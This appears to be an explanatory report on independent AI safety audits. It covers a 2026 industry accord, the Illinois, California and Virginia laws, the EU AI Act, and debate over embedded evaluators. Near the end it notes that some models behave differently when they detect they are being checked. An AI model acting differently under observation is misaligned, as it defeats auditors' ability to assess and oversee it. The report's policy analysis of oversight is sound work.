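On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. This is close to the three lines model that auditors use inside companies, with an outside assessor added.

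The accord creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms for the companies similarly.

In early December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

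| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

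An audit compares evidence with stated criteria, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that could serve as criteria. Each company will then have both chosen its auditor and written the standards. The auditor also doesn't have to finish by any set date, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a small job. Desai points out that two developers could both keep this promise with audits of very different quality, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest.

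The board committee is the most promising part. If its members, rather than the executives whose work is under review, choose the auditor and set the fee, the arrangement will resemble the one Congress adopted after Enron.

### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

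The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets much stricter independence rules than the accord. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, list everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest.

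Some of Enron's problems could still occur. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor can also sell the developer consulting. The audit rules don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. A developer can't pay less for an unfavorable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year, which may influence the auditor just as much.

The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns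 allow. The state can request the report, but that copy is also subject to redactions, so officials may not be able to check whether a redaction was justified.

The audit tests whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means writing a safety framework, publishing it and following it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One might promise extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on an exam about biological weapons, and another only for models that score above 90%. If both keep their promises, both could get clean reports, although the second may release a far more dangerous model.

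Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. Avoiding a first penalty might therefore not save a developer any money. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

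### California and Virginia

California's SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, a way of designating auditors as "independent verification organizations." The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the control of the companies it assesses and whether it manages its conflicts of interest. Designated organizations can charge a reasonable market rate but can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

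The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization or ending its designation, which must cover misleading audit reports and conflicts of interest. These procedures would give California some of the oversight provided by a body that audits auditors, though the law doesn't require the agency to repeat any audits.

An organization applying for approval proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. This is sensible while the science is changing fast, but two approved organizations could measure different things and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Each has to report changes in its funding and summarize its methods once a year, which should at least make such differences visible.

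SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire one of these organizations. An early version of the bill gave companies a strong reason to do so, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this presumption, and an audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping it was probably wise, because the legal protection would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers.

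The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition, which testified on the California bills. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate licensing for AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. Illinois's audit requirement for developers starts on January 1, 2028, the same day as California's deadline for its criteria. The earliest audits may therefore begin before any state has a working system for approving auditors.

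### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more ordinary business systems. It classes tools for hiring people and judging their creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would apply to the employer and the bank in the earlier examples if they operated in the EU. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure this. The act doesn't choose the metrics or set a minimum score.

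Under the EU AI Act, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to check that it meets the act's requirements. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as certain medical devices, need an outside assessor called a notified body. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and its competitors, can't have helped design the system, and can't do consulting that would compromise their judgment. National authorities approve and monitor them, but the provider can usually choose which one to use and pays for the work. These are some of the most detailed independence rules, but they don't protect job applicants or borrowers, because providers assess hiring and lending tools themselves.

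The duties for uses such as hiring and lending were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators have moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products would move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, including with simulated attacks. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they should also use independent outside evaluators in most cases.

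### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Industry groups have generally preferred internal assessments. BSA, which represents business software companies, has argued that outside audits could expose confidential information, are costly and lack mature standards. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the Illinois bill on the grounds that there is no standard method for these audits, no recognized class of qualified auditors and no agreement on what counts as sufficient evidence.

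Supporters of outside audits answer that a company shouldn't grade its own work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. The group also concedes much of the industry's point about standards. It says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want are notoriously hard to build, and it sees little agreement on which risks matter most.

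The cost objection is stronger for small companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is at most 0.12% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, but 6% to 12% for a start-up with $5 million. A start-up would normally need a simpler audit, but Desai worries that small firms still couldn't afford the process. The revenue threshold in Illinois largely avoids this problem.

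Confidentiality is a real concern, but it mostly affects how to conduct an audit. Reading rooms and redactions protect secrets but make the results harder for the public to check.

Immature standards are the most serious objection. No auditor can give a reliable opinion on whether a frontier model is "safe" if experts don't agree on how to measure safety. But an auditor can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised, reported all the results and acted when a model crossed a threshold. Illinois asks mainly for this narrower kind of audit and gave developers and auditors about 18 months to prepare. Waiting for mature standards before requiring audits might also take a very long time, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy.

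A legal duty to audit can still have little effect. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and researchers found few published audits. The Illinois law is harder to avoid because it applies based on computing power and revenue, which are easier to verify than how much a recruiter relies on a score.

Audit firms mostly support compulsory standards for their own profession. Desai wants minimum qualifications, clear reports on what an audit covered, and accreditation where appropriate. Her own firm would gain from all three. Her proposals are similar to reforms that worked reasonably well in finance, but the firms that expect to profit shouldn't be the only ones to decide who qualifies. California's working groups have to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so other interests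 are also represented.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

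Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, strongly objects to the plan. Chiodo expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday staff drinks to become friends with the people they are supposed to criticize. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Enron's auditor, Andersen, worked in Enron's building for years, which supports their concern.

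However, Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since someone with a million files and nobody to ask can't get anything done. That access is hard to get without spending time with the staff. Companies could reduce the risk by replacing the evaluators regularly and leaving decisions about their pay and promotion entirely to an outside organization. A second team that never visits the company could review their conclusions.

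Redaction is harder to solve. Chiodo believes that if a company's first proposal includes a right to withhold material, the company has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets redacted. Amodei's promise not to remove unfavorable findings helps only if someone can enforce it, because an embarrassing fact about how a model was trained may also be a trade secret, which would give the company another reason to redact it.

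The terms of METR and Anthropic's November assessment were weaker than Amodei's proposal in this respect, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although METR could disclose the fact of the redactions. The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so these terms don't show that Anthropic broke its promise. They do suggest that it would be useful for future agreements to give the evaluator the right to state publicly that a redaction made the report misleading.

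Embedded evaluators might also affect the models they study, because some models behave differently when they detect who is using them. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's work when it has no cue that it is being checked, which would be easier for someone with access to internal records. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, cautions that sampling everyday use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Deliberate tests seem to complement such sampling, since they can explore situations the model hasn't encountered yet.

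There may not be enough people to do these audits. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees at Anthropic. All six companies that signed the accord have promised to hire an auditor by the end of December.
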